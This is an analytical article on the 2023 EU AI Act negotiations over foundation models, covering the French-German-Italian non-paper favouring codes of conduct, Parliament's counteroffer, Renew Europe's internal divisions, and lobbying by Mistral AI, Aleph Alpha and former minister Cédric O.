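# Renew Europe and the 2023 French-German-Italian push against binding foundation model rules

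## The AI Act negotiations and Renew Europe's place in them before November 2023

The AI Act is the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. In November 2023, weeks before negotiators hoped to settle the text, France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models, which are large AI models that are trained on broad data and can be built into many applications. Renew Europe, the liberal and centrist group in the European Parliament, had people on both sides. Its Romanian member Dragoș Tudorache was negotiating for Parliament and wanted binding rules, while parties from the same group held the digital portfolios in the French and German governments.

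### Sorting AI by use, and why GPT-4 did not fit

The AI Act regulates AI mainly according to its use. The law firm Cooley (2025) lists four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Act bans unacceptable uses, such as the social scoring of citizens. High-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, are legal, but the provider must manage the risks, document the system and allow for human oversight. Most chatbots are limited-risk, and their users must be told that they are talking to a machine. Spam filters are minimal-risk, and their providers have almost no duties under the Act.

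All of this assumes that someone can say what a system is for, which nobody can do for GPT-4. GPT-4 is a model that the American company OpenAI trained to produce text in response to text. ChatGPT is an application that OpenAI built around its models, with a chat window, user accounts and filters. OpenAI also sells other companies access to GPT-4, and one might use it for a tutoring service while another builds a tool that ranks job applicants. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, the maker of the ranking tool alone would have carried the high-risk duties. It would have had to vouch for a model whose training it had never seen, while OpenAI, the only firm able to change that model, would have had no duties for GPT-4 itself.

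The member states had noticed the gap before ChatGPT existed. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) traces three attempts to deal with it in the Council of the EU, where the national governments sit. Slovenia, chairing the Council in late 2021, left general-purpose AI outside the law unless it was sold or used for a purpose the law covered. France, chairing in early 2022, reversed this and put some duties on general-purpose AI that could end up in high-risk uses. The Czech presidency then went further. The governments adopted the resulting position unanimously on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, so France, Germany and Italy all backed it. But the duties applied to general-purpose *systems*, meaning applications such as ChatGPT, with no separate duties for the models underneath.

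### Who negotiates, and how the Council votes

Both Parliament and the Council had to approve the AI Act. The two bodies negotiate a common text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. Parliament sends its co-rapporteurs, the two members who draft its position. The government holding the Council's six-month presidency speaks for the member states, and from July to December 2023 that was Spain. Between the political rounds, staff work through the wording in technical meetings.

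Spain needed a mandate from Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, for any offer it made to Parliament. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated 17 October, sets out Spain's plan for foundation models. Spain would sound out governments and Parliament on some broad ideas at the fourth trilogue on 24 October, have officials draft the text, and then ask Coreper for a revised mandate before the next trilogue on 6 December. Governments that disliked the ideas therefore had about six weeks to object before Spain could commit them to anything.

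Any vote required a qualified majority. A law passes when 55% of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population, vote for it. A blocking minority needs at least four states representing more than 35% of the population. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, an abstention counts as a vote against.

France, Germany and Italy together had about 47% of the EU's population in 2023. Blocking the law in the Council required at least four governments representing more than 35% of the population, so they needed one more government, of any size, to vote against it or abstain. The timing also helped them, because Spain's Council presidency ended in December and European elections were due in June 2024, so even a delay could have put the whole law at risk.

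### Article 28b of Parliament's text

Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers. Its new Article 28b gave providers of foundation models duties concerning the model itself. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis 2023) gives the main argument for these duties, which is that a security gap or a bias in the model can spread into every application built on it.

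Providers had to meet these duties before putting a model on the market, whether they sold it alone, embedded it in a product, offered it as an online service or released it under an open-source licence. According to Holistic AI's *Regulating Foundation Models and Generative AI*, they had to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They could train only on datasets they had examined for suitability and bias. The law firm CMS's *AI Act* guide also lists appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability and cybersecurity throughout the model's life, compliance with energy standards, a quality management system, and technical documentation that the provider had to keep for ten years.

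Providers also had to register each model in an EU database and disclose the computing power it required, its capabilities and limits, its foreseeable risks and its test results. Makers of generative models, which produce text or images, had to add safeguards against unlawful output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Fines could reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*, an article from the news service Agence Europe.

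Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, assessed a slightly modified version of the disclosure items one by one and judged that most would cost very little, since developers already hold the information. That estimate leaves out legal staff, and the centre conceded that naming data sources might expose a developer to liability. The centre did not feel able to estimate the cost of the heavier duties, such as data governance and outside audits, which it wanted to reserve for the models with the greatest impact.

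The more awkward feature of Article 28b was that it subjected a start-up's modest model to the same list of obligations as GPT-4. Tudorache more or less conceded this in an interview on the eve of the October trilogue. Fleming-Jones, in *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*, quotes him as saying that the term had expanded to include smaller models and that negotiators were looking for technical criteria to narrow it. He was blunt about the prospect of dropping the provision altogether: "I don't see any scenario in which it disappears."

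### The Spanish presidency's tiered approach

In its October note, Spain proposed three tiers, with light duties for everyone and heavy ones for only a few. All three tiers involved red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses.

| Tier | What it covered | What the provider would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| All foundation models | Any model able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently | Document the model, its training and the results of internal red-teaming; evaluate it with standard tests; inform downstream developers and let them test it |
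| Very capable foundation models | Models above a threshold of training compute | All of the above, plus external red-teaming, a system for assessing and mitigating risks, and regular checks by independent auditors |
| General-purpose AI systems at scale | Systems with 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users | External red-teaming and a system for assessing and mitigating risks |

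The Spanish presidency proposed using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into producing a model, as a stand-in for capability because nobody had a reliable way to measure capability directly. A model above a compute threshold would count as very capable unless its provider could show otherwise. A new AI Office inside the Commission could also classify a model below the threshold as very capable and, as a last resort, suspend a model. Spain gave no figure for the threshold but suggested pegging it to the strongest models expected in 2024 and 2025, so GPT-4, released in March 2023, might well have fallen below it. ChatGPT could still have landed in the third tier because of its user numbers.

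The note also proposed that providers of very capable models write a code of conduct together, with the AI Office monitoring their compliance. The code would help them carry out the risk assessments that the law itself would require. Codes were therefore not in dispute in October, but in November the three governments would ask for a code without that legal requirement.

Some European developers objected at once to the compute threshold, though not to binding rules in general. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement of 24 October that the German model developer Aleph Alpha co-signed, called the threshold neither adequate nor practical. It denied any correlation between compute and capability beyond sheer size. That goes too far, since successive generations of models had become more capable as their developers used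 more compute. The complaint that any fixed number would soon go out of date was sounder, and Spain had already provided for updates. The signatories proposed instead to require every provider to document its model, data and risks, and to test the model internally. Providers that published the model and its risk documentation would have no further duties, while those that kept their models closed would also face external red-teaming and audits. Aleph Alpha, one of the firms that Berlin was anxious to protect, thus endorsed mandatory duties for every foundation model two weeks before the breakdown.

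The trilogue of 24 October seemed to settle the principle of tiers, which Parliament accepted in place of its uniform list, according to Kohn and van Neerven. The presidency circulated a draft on 5 November. The Council and Parliament still disagreed over who would define the top tier. The Council wanted the Commission to do it by secondary legislation within 18 months of the law's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act. On 7 November Spain added a plan for enforcement. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes a plan in which the Commission alone would investigate breaches of certain foundation model duties, and could demand access to the models and impose sanctions.

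### Renew Europe in Parliament and in government

Renew Europe had about a hundred of Parliament's 705 seats in 2023, which made it the third-largest group. Like every group there, it was an alliance of national parties. Its largest contingent was French and included President Emmanuel Macron's party, Renaissance, and two allies, the centrist MoDem and Horizons. Germany's liberal Free Democrats (FDP) also belonged to the group. Stéphane Séjourné was both the group's chair and Renaissance's secretary-general.

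Tudorache, a vice-president of the group, led work on the AI Act for Parliament's civil liberties committee. Brando Benifei, an Italian from the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), did the same for the internal market committee. Their mandate came from the whole Parliament, where 499 members had voted for the text, rather than from their groups, so party headquarters in Paris or Berlin could not instruct Tudorache to drop it.

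In France, the minister delegate for digital affairs was Jean-Noël Barrot of MoDem, who worked under the economy minister, Bruno Le Maire of Renaissance. Both parties belonged to Renew. In Germany, Volker Wissing of the FDP was minister for digital affairs and transport, but the FDP was a junior partner in a coalition led by the Social Democrat Olaf Scholz, and a Green, Robert Habeck, ran the economics ministry. Renew's parties were therefore more responsible for the French position than for the German one.

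Italy does not fit the pattern. The parties in Giorgia Meloni's government, Brothers of Italy, the League and Forza Italia, all sat in other groups, and Renew's Italian allies were in opposition. Spain's government, which had designed the tiers, was led by Socialists, from the same political family as Benifei. What happened next was partly due to party lines, but probably more to national industrial interest.

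### The breakdown of 9 and 10 November

On 9 November the Council's working party on telecommunications, the committee of national officials that handled the AI Act, met to discuss the Spanish draft. France and Germany, with Italy's support, opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Mangin reported a few days later, in *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, that they wanted the law to regulate AI systems according to their risk, and not the models themselves. They also argued that binding rules would hurt European developers such as France's Mistral AI, which had been lobbying against the rules.

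Kohn and van Neerven call this a U-turn, and it certainly felt like one to the negotiators, because the tiers had looked agreed two weeks earlier. The governments reversed the course of the talks, but they had never formally approved the tiers. Spain had asked them only for "early feedback", and the one position they had adopted together, in December 2022, also dealt with systems and not models.

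The next day, Friday 10 November, Parliament's team walked out of a technical meeting with the presidency, reportedly two hours early, because there was nothing left to discuss. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German conservative member Axel Voss, was among those who left. He told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that at that moment he would have given the law a chance of "maybe 0% or 10%". By the following Wednesday he had raised his estimate back to even odds, and Spain was mediating directly between the objecting governments and Parliament. Tudorache, speaking at the same conference in Brussels, called foundation models the "most difficult" issue still open and said there were "strong forces at play here". Three days later the French, German and Italian governments set out their alternative in a joint paper.

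## The joint paper, Parliament's reply and the division within Renew Europe

The three governments circulated their joint paper on Saturday 18 November 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. It was a non-paper, an unofficial position document that governments share during negotiations. Part of its wording dated from before the breakdown, when the three countries' economy ministers met in Rome in late October. TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* quotes a press release in which the ministers promised to reduce "unnecessary administrative burdens on Companies that would hinder Europe's ability to innovate". The non-paper repeats those words exactly. Paris, Berlin and Rome had therefore been coordinating their line before Spain circulated its draft on 5 November.

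### What "mandatory self-regulation" meant

In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, Italy, France and Germany supported comprehensive regulation of AI systems. They argued that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", and asked for a clear distinction between models and the general-purpose systems that companies build on them, with legal duties applying to the systems. Meyer (2023) writes in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the Act would therefore have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4.

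For foundation models, the governments opposed "un-tested norms" and any two-tier approach. They instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and named two starting points. One was the Hiroshima process, under which the G7 countries had published a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI on 30 October. The other was Article 69 of the draft Act, which encouraged companies with lower-risk systems to adopt the high-risk requirements voluntarily.

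The mandatory part was the model card. Developers would have had to publish one for each foundation model, explaining how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The governments suggested including the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), the intended uses and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, but left the exact contents to "best practices within the developers community". The proposal omitted much of Article 28b, including any legal duty to reduce the risks developers found, examine training data for bias or reach a particular level of performance or security.

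An "AI governance body" could write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the body would publish suspected violations, putting the developer's reputation at risk from the start. The governments wanted no sanctions initially. A sanction system could follow only after an observation period, and only if developers had repeatedly broken the code's transparency requirements and failed to correct the problem after being reported. The authorities would first have to analyse the failures and carry out an impact assessment.

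If a developer's own testers had found that its model gave useful help to people writing malware, the developer could have met the one mandatory requirement by reporting this honestly in a model card, and gone on selling the model unchanged. The code might also have contained promises about security, since the governments wanted it to protect models "against abuse", but breaking those promises would not have counted towards sanctions, which concerned only transparency. A developer that published no card would have faced bad publicity and perhaps, some years later, a fine, which would probably have needed new legislation.

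It is unclear whether every developer would have had to take part. The governments wrote that a card must exist "for each foundation model", which suggests that the requirement applied to all developers. Euronews' *EU AI Act*, a Reuters report based on the same document, describes the commitments as voluntary but binding on the providers that sign up. The governments did not say in the non-paper what would happen to a company that refused to sign, or that signed and later left.

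### The case for regulating uses

The day before the paper circulated, President Macron called for regulation that was "controlled, not punitive, to preserve innovation" and that covered uses rather than technologies. He was speaking in a video message to a start-up event in Paris, as Firstpost's *France Prez Emmanuel Macron warns against over regulating artificial intelligence* (2023) reports. Volker Wissing, Germany's FDP digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications if it wanted "to play in the top AI league worldwide".

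There is a serious case for regulating the uses of a model instead of the model itself. The same model can write advertising copy, where a mistake does little harm, and help a hospital decide which patients to see first, where a mistake may kill someone. If the law regulates the model, legislators must either assume the worst use, which needlessly burdens copywriters, or write duties so general that nobody knows how to comply. If it regulates the use, they can require the level of care each use needs. The Commission's original 2021 proposal took this approach.

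In a statement that the software developer Willison reproduces on his blog, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral AI, compared a foundation model to the programming language C. People write malware in C, he argued, and governments respond by banning malware and strengthening networks, without regulating the language. He also called models an "engine" and said that nobody can regulate an engine "devoid of usage".

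Neither comparison holds up very well. A C compiler translates a programmer's instructions, so whoever wants malware in C has to know how to write it. A language model can supply that knowledge, and its developer decides through training how readily it does so. The EU already sets emission limits for the engines that go into diggers and tractors. These limits vary with the type of machine, which is a point in Mensch's favour, but the engine's manufacturer still has to meet them.

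Robert Habeck, Germany's Green economics minister, made the economic argument in October, warning that very large companies might cope with the Act while smaller ones such as Aleph Alpha struggled. "If Europe has the best regulation but no European companies, we haven't won much", he told a press conference on Aleph Alpha's $500 million funding round. Bruno Le Maire, the French economy minister, said at the British AI Safety Summit in November that "before regulating, we must innovate". A spokesperson for Germany's representation in Brussels told TIME that regulating the models "too much too early" would hold back the companies at the forefront.

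This was a good objection to Parliament's uniform list from June, but a much weaker one to the Spanish tiers, which reserved the heavy duties for models above a high compute threshold. By mid-November Mistral had released one model, which had seven billion parameters and was far below such a threshold. The governments still rejected the tiers outright, and the non-paper gives no reason. Euronews gives one: lighter rules for small European providers might make customers trust them less, so the same rules should bind everyone. That is hard to reconcile with Habeck's worry, because small firms would not benefit from having the same duties as OpenAI if those duties were too heavy for them. Both arguments can hold only if the common rules are very light, as the non-paper's were. A simpler explanation is that Paris and Berlin expected their companies to reach the top tier before long and did not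 want them to face heavy duties when they did, though no minister put it in those terms.

The governments' strongest point was their objection to "un-tested norms", because the standard tests that Spain's tiers relied on did not yet exist in any settled form. Franziska Brantner, Habeck's state secretary, described the field as "a technological and legal terrain that has not yet been defined". This is a good reason to keep detailed test methods out of a law that takes years to amend, but a poor reason to leave out any duty to test, especially since the governments wanted developers to publish red-teaming results.

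Wissing also told the German parliament's digital committee on 13 December that the G7 code was the right approach because it created equal conditions internationally and because countries could control AI's safety risks only by acting globally, according to the minutes in the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023). But the AI Act would also bind American companies when they sold in Europe, so conditions within the European market would have been equal anyway. The G7 code had no means of enforcement, and China was not in the G7.

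### The case for regulating models

Parliament's negotiators began their argument with the company that buys access to a model. If a recruitment tool built on GPT-4 ranks women lower, the tool's developer can change its instructions to the model, filter the results or switch to another supplier. But without documentation from OpenAI, it may not be able to find the source of the bias. A law that regulates only uses therefore puts the duty on a company that often cannot carry it out and is often the smaller of the two.

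The governments answered that the codes would ensure the "flow of information in the value chain". They thereby conceded that the customer needs information from the developer, but left the customer no way to get it if the developer refuses. Axel Voss, the conservative who had followed the file for Parliament's legal affairs committee, wrote in a post that Meyer quotes that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act".

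The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wanted strict rules for powerful AI, rejects one possible defence of the non-paper, that customers would refuse to buy undocumented models. Its paper *Protect the EU AI Act* argues that with so few suppliers, neither users nor downstream developers will be able to avoid their products, and that a developer that faces no consequences has little reason to care. The group also pointed to X, formerly Twitter, which left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation without the Commission being able to stop it. The comparison is only partly fair, because the non-paper would have made model cards mandatory but left the rest of its code without penalties.

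Parliament's side also argued that some harm arises before anyone builds an application. TIME cites a report by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, that had more than 50 signatories. The report gives the example of developers violating people's privacy while collecting training data. Rules on how AI is used, for instance in hospitals or recruitment, would not apply to that stage. It was not the best example, because EU data protection law already applied to the collection, and the three governments had mentioned that law in their paper.

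The objection about misuse is harder for the governments to answer. A group of critics writing in Le Monde (2023) warned of a flood of disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity accidents from models that can produce false information and take unwanted actions. Use-based rules work best on legitimate companies with a product to register, not on the people who cause this kind of harm. A swindler who uses a chatbot to write convincing letters is already breaking the law and won't fill in a conformity assessment. Police can pursue the swindler afterwards, but only the developer can make the model less helpful to thousands of swindlers beforehand.

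On balance, Parliament had the stronger case that developers should have some binding duties. The non-paper largely accepted the need for documentation and testing but disputed whether anyone should be able to enforce them. The governments had a stronger case against the heavier duties, because nobody in November 2023 could define precisely which models were dangerous enough to warrant them or reliably estimate their cost.

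### Parliament's offer of 27 November

Parliament's negotiators had begun looking for a compromise before the non-paper appeared. On 15 November Brando Benifei, the Socialist co-rapporteur, raised the possibility of leaving foundation models out of the main text and settling the details later through the future AI supervisory body and implementing acts (detailed rules that the Commission adopts under a law). He added that "delegating is not the desired scenario".

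On 19 November, the day after the non-paper, the Commission proposed a text that kept two tiers but added only a non-binding code of conduct for the most powerful models. According to Meyer, the text replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models" and obliged the makers of especially powerful ones to document them and accept official monitoring. Members of Parliament discussed it with senior Commission and Council officials on 21 November. They reached no agreement, but two officials who attended told TIME that they expected talks to continue on the basis of that text. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green on Parliament's negotiating team, had already called a similar approach "an absolute no go" on 14 November, when she said that the Council seemed to want basically nothing for smaller models and perhaps transparency for bigger ones.

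Benifei took the same position in public. "We are not prepared to accept light self-regulation for the most powerful models", he told the Italian news agency ANSA in a report of 23 November (Briganti, 2023). He cited OpenAI, whose board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November and taken him back within five days. Benifei thought this showed how unstable the governance of such companies was. His point was reasonable, because self-regulation depends on a company's leaders keeping promises that their successors may not feel bound by. He was also willing to limit the rules to general-purpose models.

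At a technical meeting on Monday 27 November, Parliament's team made an offer. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* describes its main elements:

- Parliament would accept a code of conduct, provided that the law also contained some basic obligations, such as giving other companies the technical information they needed to comply with the Act.
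- Models that posed systemic risks, meaning risks on a large scale, would have binding duties on cybersecurity, on evaluation and testing, and on environmental impact.
- The future AI Office could examine a model's documentation and evaluate the model itself.
- The criteria for sorting models could change as the technology developed, and models for fundamental research could fall outside the rules.

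In June, Parliament had wanted one list of duties for every foundation model. Its negotiators had now accepted the tiers that Spain wanted and the codes that the three governments wanted. The updatable criteria also partly met the complaint about untested norms. But the negotiators still insisted on a legal minimum for everyone and enforceable duties for the most powerful models.

The Spanish presidency refused, telling Parliament's team that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, even though Spain had itself proposed binding tiers in October. The most likely reason is that Spain could not promise Parliament something that the governments would then reject. The German news service Table.Media (2023) had predicted on 21 November that the Council would have no qualified majority for statutory rules on foundation models.

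But the three governments were not equally determined. When the member states' ambassadors met on 1 December, France still wanted what Table.Media calls "regulated self-regulation", while other countries were somewhat more flexible. Spain was confident it could bring all three back behind a common Council position.

### Renew's politicians on both sides

Renew's politicians in government took the opposite side from its negotiators in Parliament. Macron, Le Maire and Wissing all publicly called for rules on uses rather than models. Wissing also told the Bundestag committee in December that he had personally proposed the G7 code of conduct to his fellow digital ministers, partly to prepare for the talks on the AI Act. If so, an FDP minister had started work on the instrument that the non-paper offered in place of binding law.

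Wissing's influence on the German position is less certain. At the same session Reinhard Brandl, a conservative member, said he liked the minister's stance on the AI Act but had no impression that it had entered the negotiations. Officials from the economics and justice ministries had just briefed the committee on the Act, and Brandl complained that the digital ministry had played no part. Wissing rejected this and said the government had spoken with one voice. Even without him, the FDP could influence the position through the justice ministry, which party member Marco Buschmann ran.

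The FDP's members in Berlin backed the policy. A Bundestag committee debated a motion from the Left party on 8 November, two days before Parliament's team walked out of the talks in Brussels. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023) records the FDP's Maximilian Funke-Kaiser warning that the motion, which would have classed all foundation models as high-risk, would drive their development out of Europe. He thanked the government for its position and called the G7 code the really important step, but he also wanted a "reasonable" legal framework.

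Dragoș Tudorache, Renew's co-rapporteur, held the opposite view but expressed it carefully. In October he had ruled out dropping the provision. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, he says that Parliament did not want to "under regulate or over regulate" foundation models, and that he was convinced the negotiators would find a way. His remark about "strong forces" did not name France, Macron or Mistral. He spoke three days before the non-paper, so he was not replying to it. He still needed a deal, which was reason enough to avoid insulting a government, so his caution does not necessarily show tact towards the largest delegation in his own group. He also had less to lose at home than a French or German liberal, because his small Romanian party, REPER, was not in government.

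Svenja Hahn's party, the FDP, was in government in Berlin. She was Renew's shadow rapporteur in the internal market committee, following the law there for the group. When the committees adopted Parliament's text in May 2023, with duties for foundation models in it, she praised its "clear liberal handwriting", according to the ALDE Party's *Svenja Hahn*. In Renew Europe's statement of 8 December 2023, after the deal, she called the agreement on general-purpose AI "extremely important" for European companies. Echoing Parliament's argument about downstream companies, she said that small firms that built systems such as ChatGPT into their own products would escape unnecessary burdens.

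Hahn was no enthusiast for regulation. Reuters' *EU clinches deal on landmark AI Act* (2023) quotes her as saying, on Renew's behalf, that the negotiators had prevented "massive overregulation". When the FDP attacked the compromise in January 2024, Table.Media reported that she objected especially to its provisions on biometric recognition in public spaces, a separate dispute. Neither of her December statements mentions the non-paper or criticises Wissing. The evidence supports a difference of substance between Hahn and her party's minister, since she welcomed binding rules that he had tried to prevent, but not an open rebellion.

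Renew as a group sided with its negotiators, at least once the deal was done. The same statement of 8 December lists "clear rules on foundation models and general purpose AI" among the Renew priorities in the compromise. Three days later Macron criticised the new law in Toulouse, according to Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023). When Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, Renew Europe (2024) still claimed a "crucial role" in securing the rules on foundation models.

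There is no record of where Stéphane Séjourné, who led both the Renew group and Macron's party, Renaissance, stood on the non-paper. The December statement quotes Tudorache and Hahn but no one from Renaissance, and the reports in TIME, Agence Europe and the IAPP do not quote any of the party's members on the non-paper either. Séjourné may have stayed out of it to avoid choosing between his president and his group's negotiator, or he may equally have left a technical file to the people in charge of it, as group leaders usually do. There is also no documented vote or letter in which Renaissance's members broke with Tudorache during these weeks, so any private pressure on him from the French delegation remains a guess.

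Other political families were divided too. Benifei was a Socialist, but the Social Democrat chancellor, Olaf Scholz, had said in October that France and Germany did not want to affect the development of models in Europe. Van Sparrentak was a Green, like Habeck and Brantner. Among the conservatives, Voss rejected the non-paper while Brandl sympathised with Wissing. In each case, the politician negotiating for Parliament wanted binding rules and colleagues in national politics were more doubtful, so liberal ideology does not explain much of the split. Members of Parliament were defending a text they had written and voted for, while ministers in Paris and Berlin had to consider national AI companies.

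## Lobbying by Mistral AI and the role of Cédric O

The French and German ministers had two companies in mind, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, and both lobbied their governments in 2023. Mistral's lobbying became a political controversy in France as well as in Brussels because its public affairs adviser, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until May 2022.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, published much of the evidence. It and its partners in France and Germany rely largely on official registers and documents they have obtained, so others can check many of their facts. Their conclusion that the start-ups "captured the policy-making process" is harder to check, because a list of meetings doesn't show who influenced whom.

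### From Mistral's founding to the autumn campaign

Former Google and Meta researchers founded Mistral in April 2023, while Parliament's committees were finishing Article 28b. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, a report from November 2023, notes that the company raised €105 million within four weeks. One major investor was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and a long-standing opponent of EU rules on AI. Just over two months after its founding, Mistral's representatives met Roberto Viola, who runs the Commission's digital department, to discuss generative AI. That is quick for a new firm, though Viola had good reason to be interested in a well-funded European rival to OpenAI.

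In the summer, about 150 European companies signed an open letter against Parliament's text. O initiated it with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of the venture fund La Famiglia. The signatories predicted "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" for companies that developed or used foundation models, and a productivity gap with the United States. The complaint about costs had some merit for small developers.

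President Macron also invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote on Twitter afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the top of the state make an announcement based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory treats this as a sign that the dinner shaped France's position on the AI Act. The remark is good evidence that Macron listened to AI founders, but weak evidence about France's position on foundation models, because Polu did not work for Mistral and the quoted text doesn't identify the announcement.

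In September the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, set up a committee to advise the government on generative AI. Its members included two of Mistral's co-founders, O and the chief executive, Arthur Mensch, as well as people from Meta, Google, Renault and Dassault Systèmes. O and Mensch were therefore official advisers to the government in the weeks before France opposed binding foundation model rules in Brussels.

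Both men also campaigned publicly that autumn. Mensch argued for regulating uses instead of models. O wrote that the planned rules would be "counterproductive" and would in practice prohibit European large language models. This exaggerated the effect of even Parliament's June text, which did not ban any models.

### Aleph Alpha's access in Berlin

The contacts in Germany are better documented. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The politicians included Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Robert Habeck and Volker Wissing. In August the company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the entire government as a guest at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg. Corporate Europe Observatory gives no similar count of Mistral's meetings in Paris.

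The campaign group LobbyControl obtained Aleph Alpha's lobbying papers, in which the company insisted that the law should regulate only the applications of AI models. The German government later took the same position. The company's demand doesn't fit well with the European AI Forum's statement of 24 October, in which Aleph Alpha accepted some mandatory duties for models. Either the company asked for more in private than in public, or it was willing to settle for less than it wanted.

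The government had its own reasons for seeking out the company. In April 2023, before the meetings began, officials in Habeck's economics ministry (BMWK) noted the wide press coverage of AI and recommended "making the BMWK visible" in the field. Some of the 12 meetings may have served the ministers' publicity as much as the company's lobbying.

### Cédric O's path from government to Mistral

According to the Prairie Institute, a French AI research institute, O advised the Socialist finance minister Pierre Moscovici from 2012 to 2014, worked for the aerospace group Safran, and was a founding member of En Marche, Macron's movement, which became Renaissance. He advised the president and prime minister on the digital economy from May 2017, and was secretary of state for digital affairs, a junior ministerial post, from March 2019 to May 2022.

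In July 2022 Cédric O founded a consulting firm, Nopeunteo, as its sole shareholder. Through it he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023, eleven months after leaving office. He advised the company on public affairs until February 2024.

As a minister in 2022, O told a technology conference in New York, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation", and said he would accept different rules in Europe and the United States to get it. A year later, however, he was organising a letter that warned such differences would open an economic gap.

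O gave his explanation under oath on 13 May 2026 to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependencies. *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the Assemblée nationale's record of the hearing, quotes him as saying that his positions had not changed "one iota". He called the original AI Act very balanced. He objected to the later decision to regulate a model by the computing power used to train it, regardless of whether it was then used to study clouds for the weather service, develop medicines or suggest cat videos. He argued that nobody regulates hammers, but the law forbids hitting people with them. The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that a hammer doesn't decide where it strikes.

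The distinction between uses and models makes his two positions compatible. In 2022 the Commission's proposal still regulated uses, and O still favours strict rules for risky uses. He told the deputies he regretted that the duties for high-risk AI, including products for children, had been postponed, even though his current company sells AI-based education products to parents and would have to comply. The 2022 quotation is also a single remark about regulation in general.

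His chronology is less convincing. O said the rules he disputes had appeared in September 2023, after an open letter from Elon Musk alarmed the Commission. But Parliament had adopted its duties for foundation models in June, and O attacked them in his own company letter that summer. He may have been thinking of the compute threshold, which Spain proposed in October. He also claimed developers above the threshold must seek authorisation, whereas the Act only requires them to notify the Commission. He admitted he could not remember the relevant article, so these may be honest mistakes. Chatelain pointed out that people speak differently for a state and for a company, but no deputy asked O which ministers or officials he had contacted for Mistral.

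### The HATVP's conditions

For three years after leaving office, a former French minister needs an opinion from the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP) before taking paid work in a company. The criminal code also bars former ministers from working for, advising or investing in a company if they supervised it, dealt with its contracts or proposed official decisions about it in the previous three years. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of €200,000.

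The HATVP applied this strictly when O wanted to join the board of Atos, a French digital services group. The state had given Atos subsidies for quantum computing, 5G and cloud projects in 2021, and O's office had advised on them. The HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022) found a substantial risk of a criminal offence and ruled the job incompatible with his former duties.

It had allowed his consulting firm a few months earlier, in the HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), on several conditions:

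- O could not advise or invest in any company covered by the criminal ban.
- Until 20 May 2025 he could not work for the ministries responsible for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs, or approach them on behalf of a client or himself.
- He could not approach ministers who had served alongside him, or certain former ministerial staff, until three years after they had stopped working together.

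The HATVP's ban on investing covered only companies that O had dealt with as minister, and Mistral did not yet exist when he left office. For other digital companies, the HATVP suggested that he consult it before buying shares or accepting them as clients. Corporate Europe Observatory overstates these conditions when it writes that the HATVP had forbidden him to "own shares in tech companies".

It is less clear whether O had to declare Mistral. The HATVP also required him to file a new request for any new professional activity within three years. O could argue that the 2022 opinion already covered Mistral if it was simply a client and an investment of Nopeunteo, but he needed a new opinion if co-founding the company and running its public affairs counted as a new activity. He knew the procedure, because he filed requests about other positions on 27 September and 10 October 2023, during the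 campaign over the AI Act.

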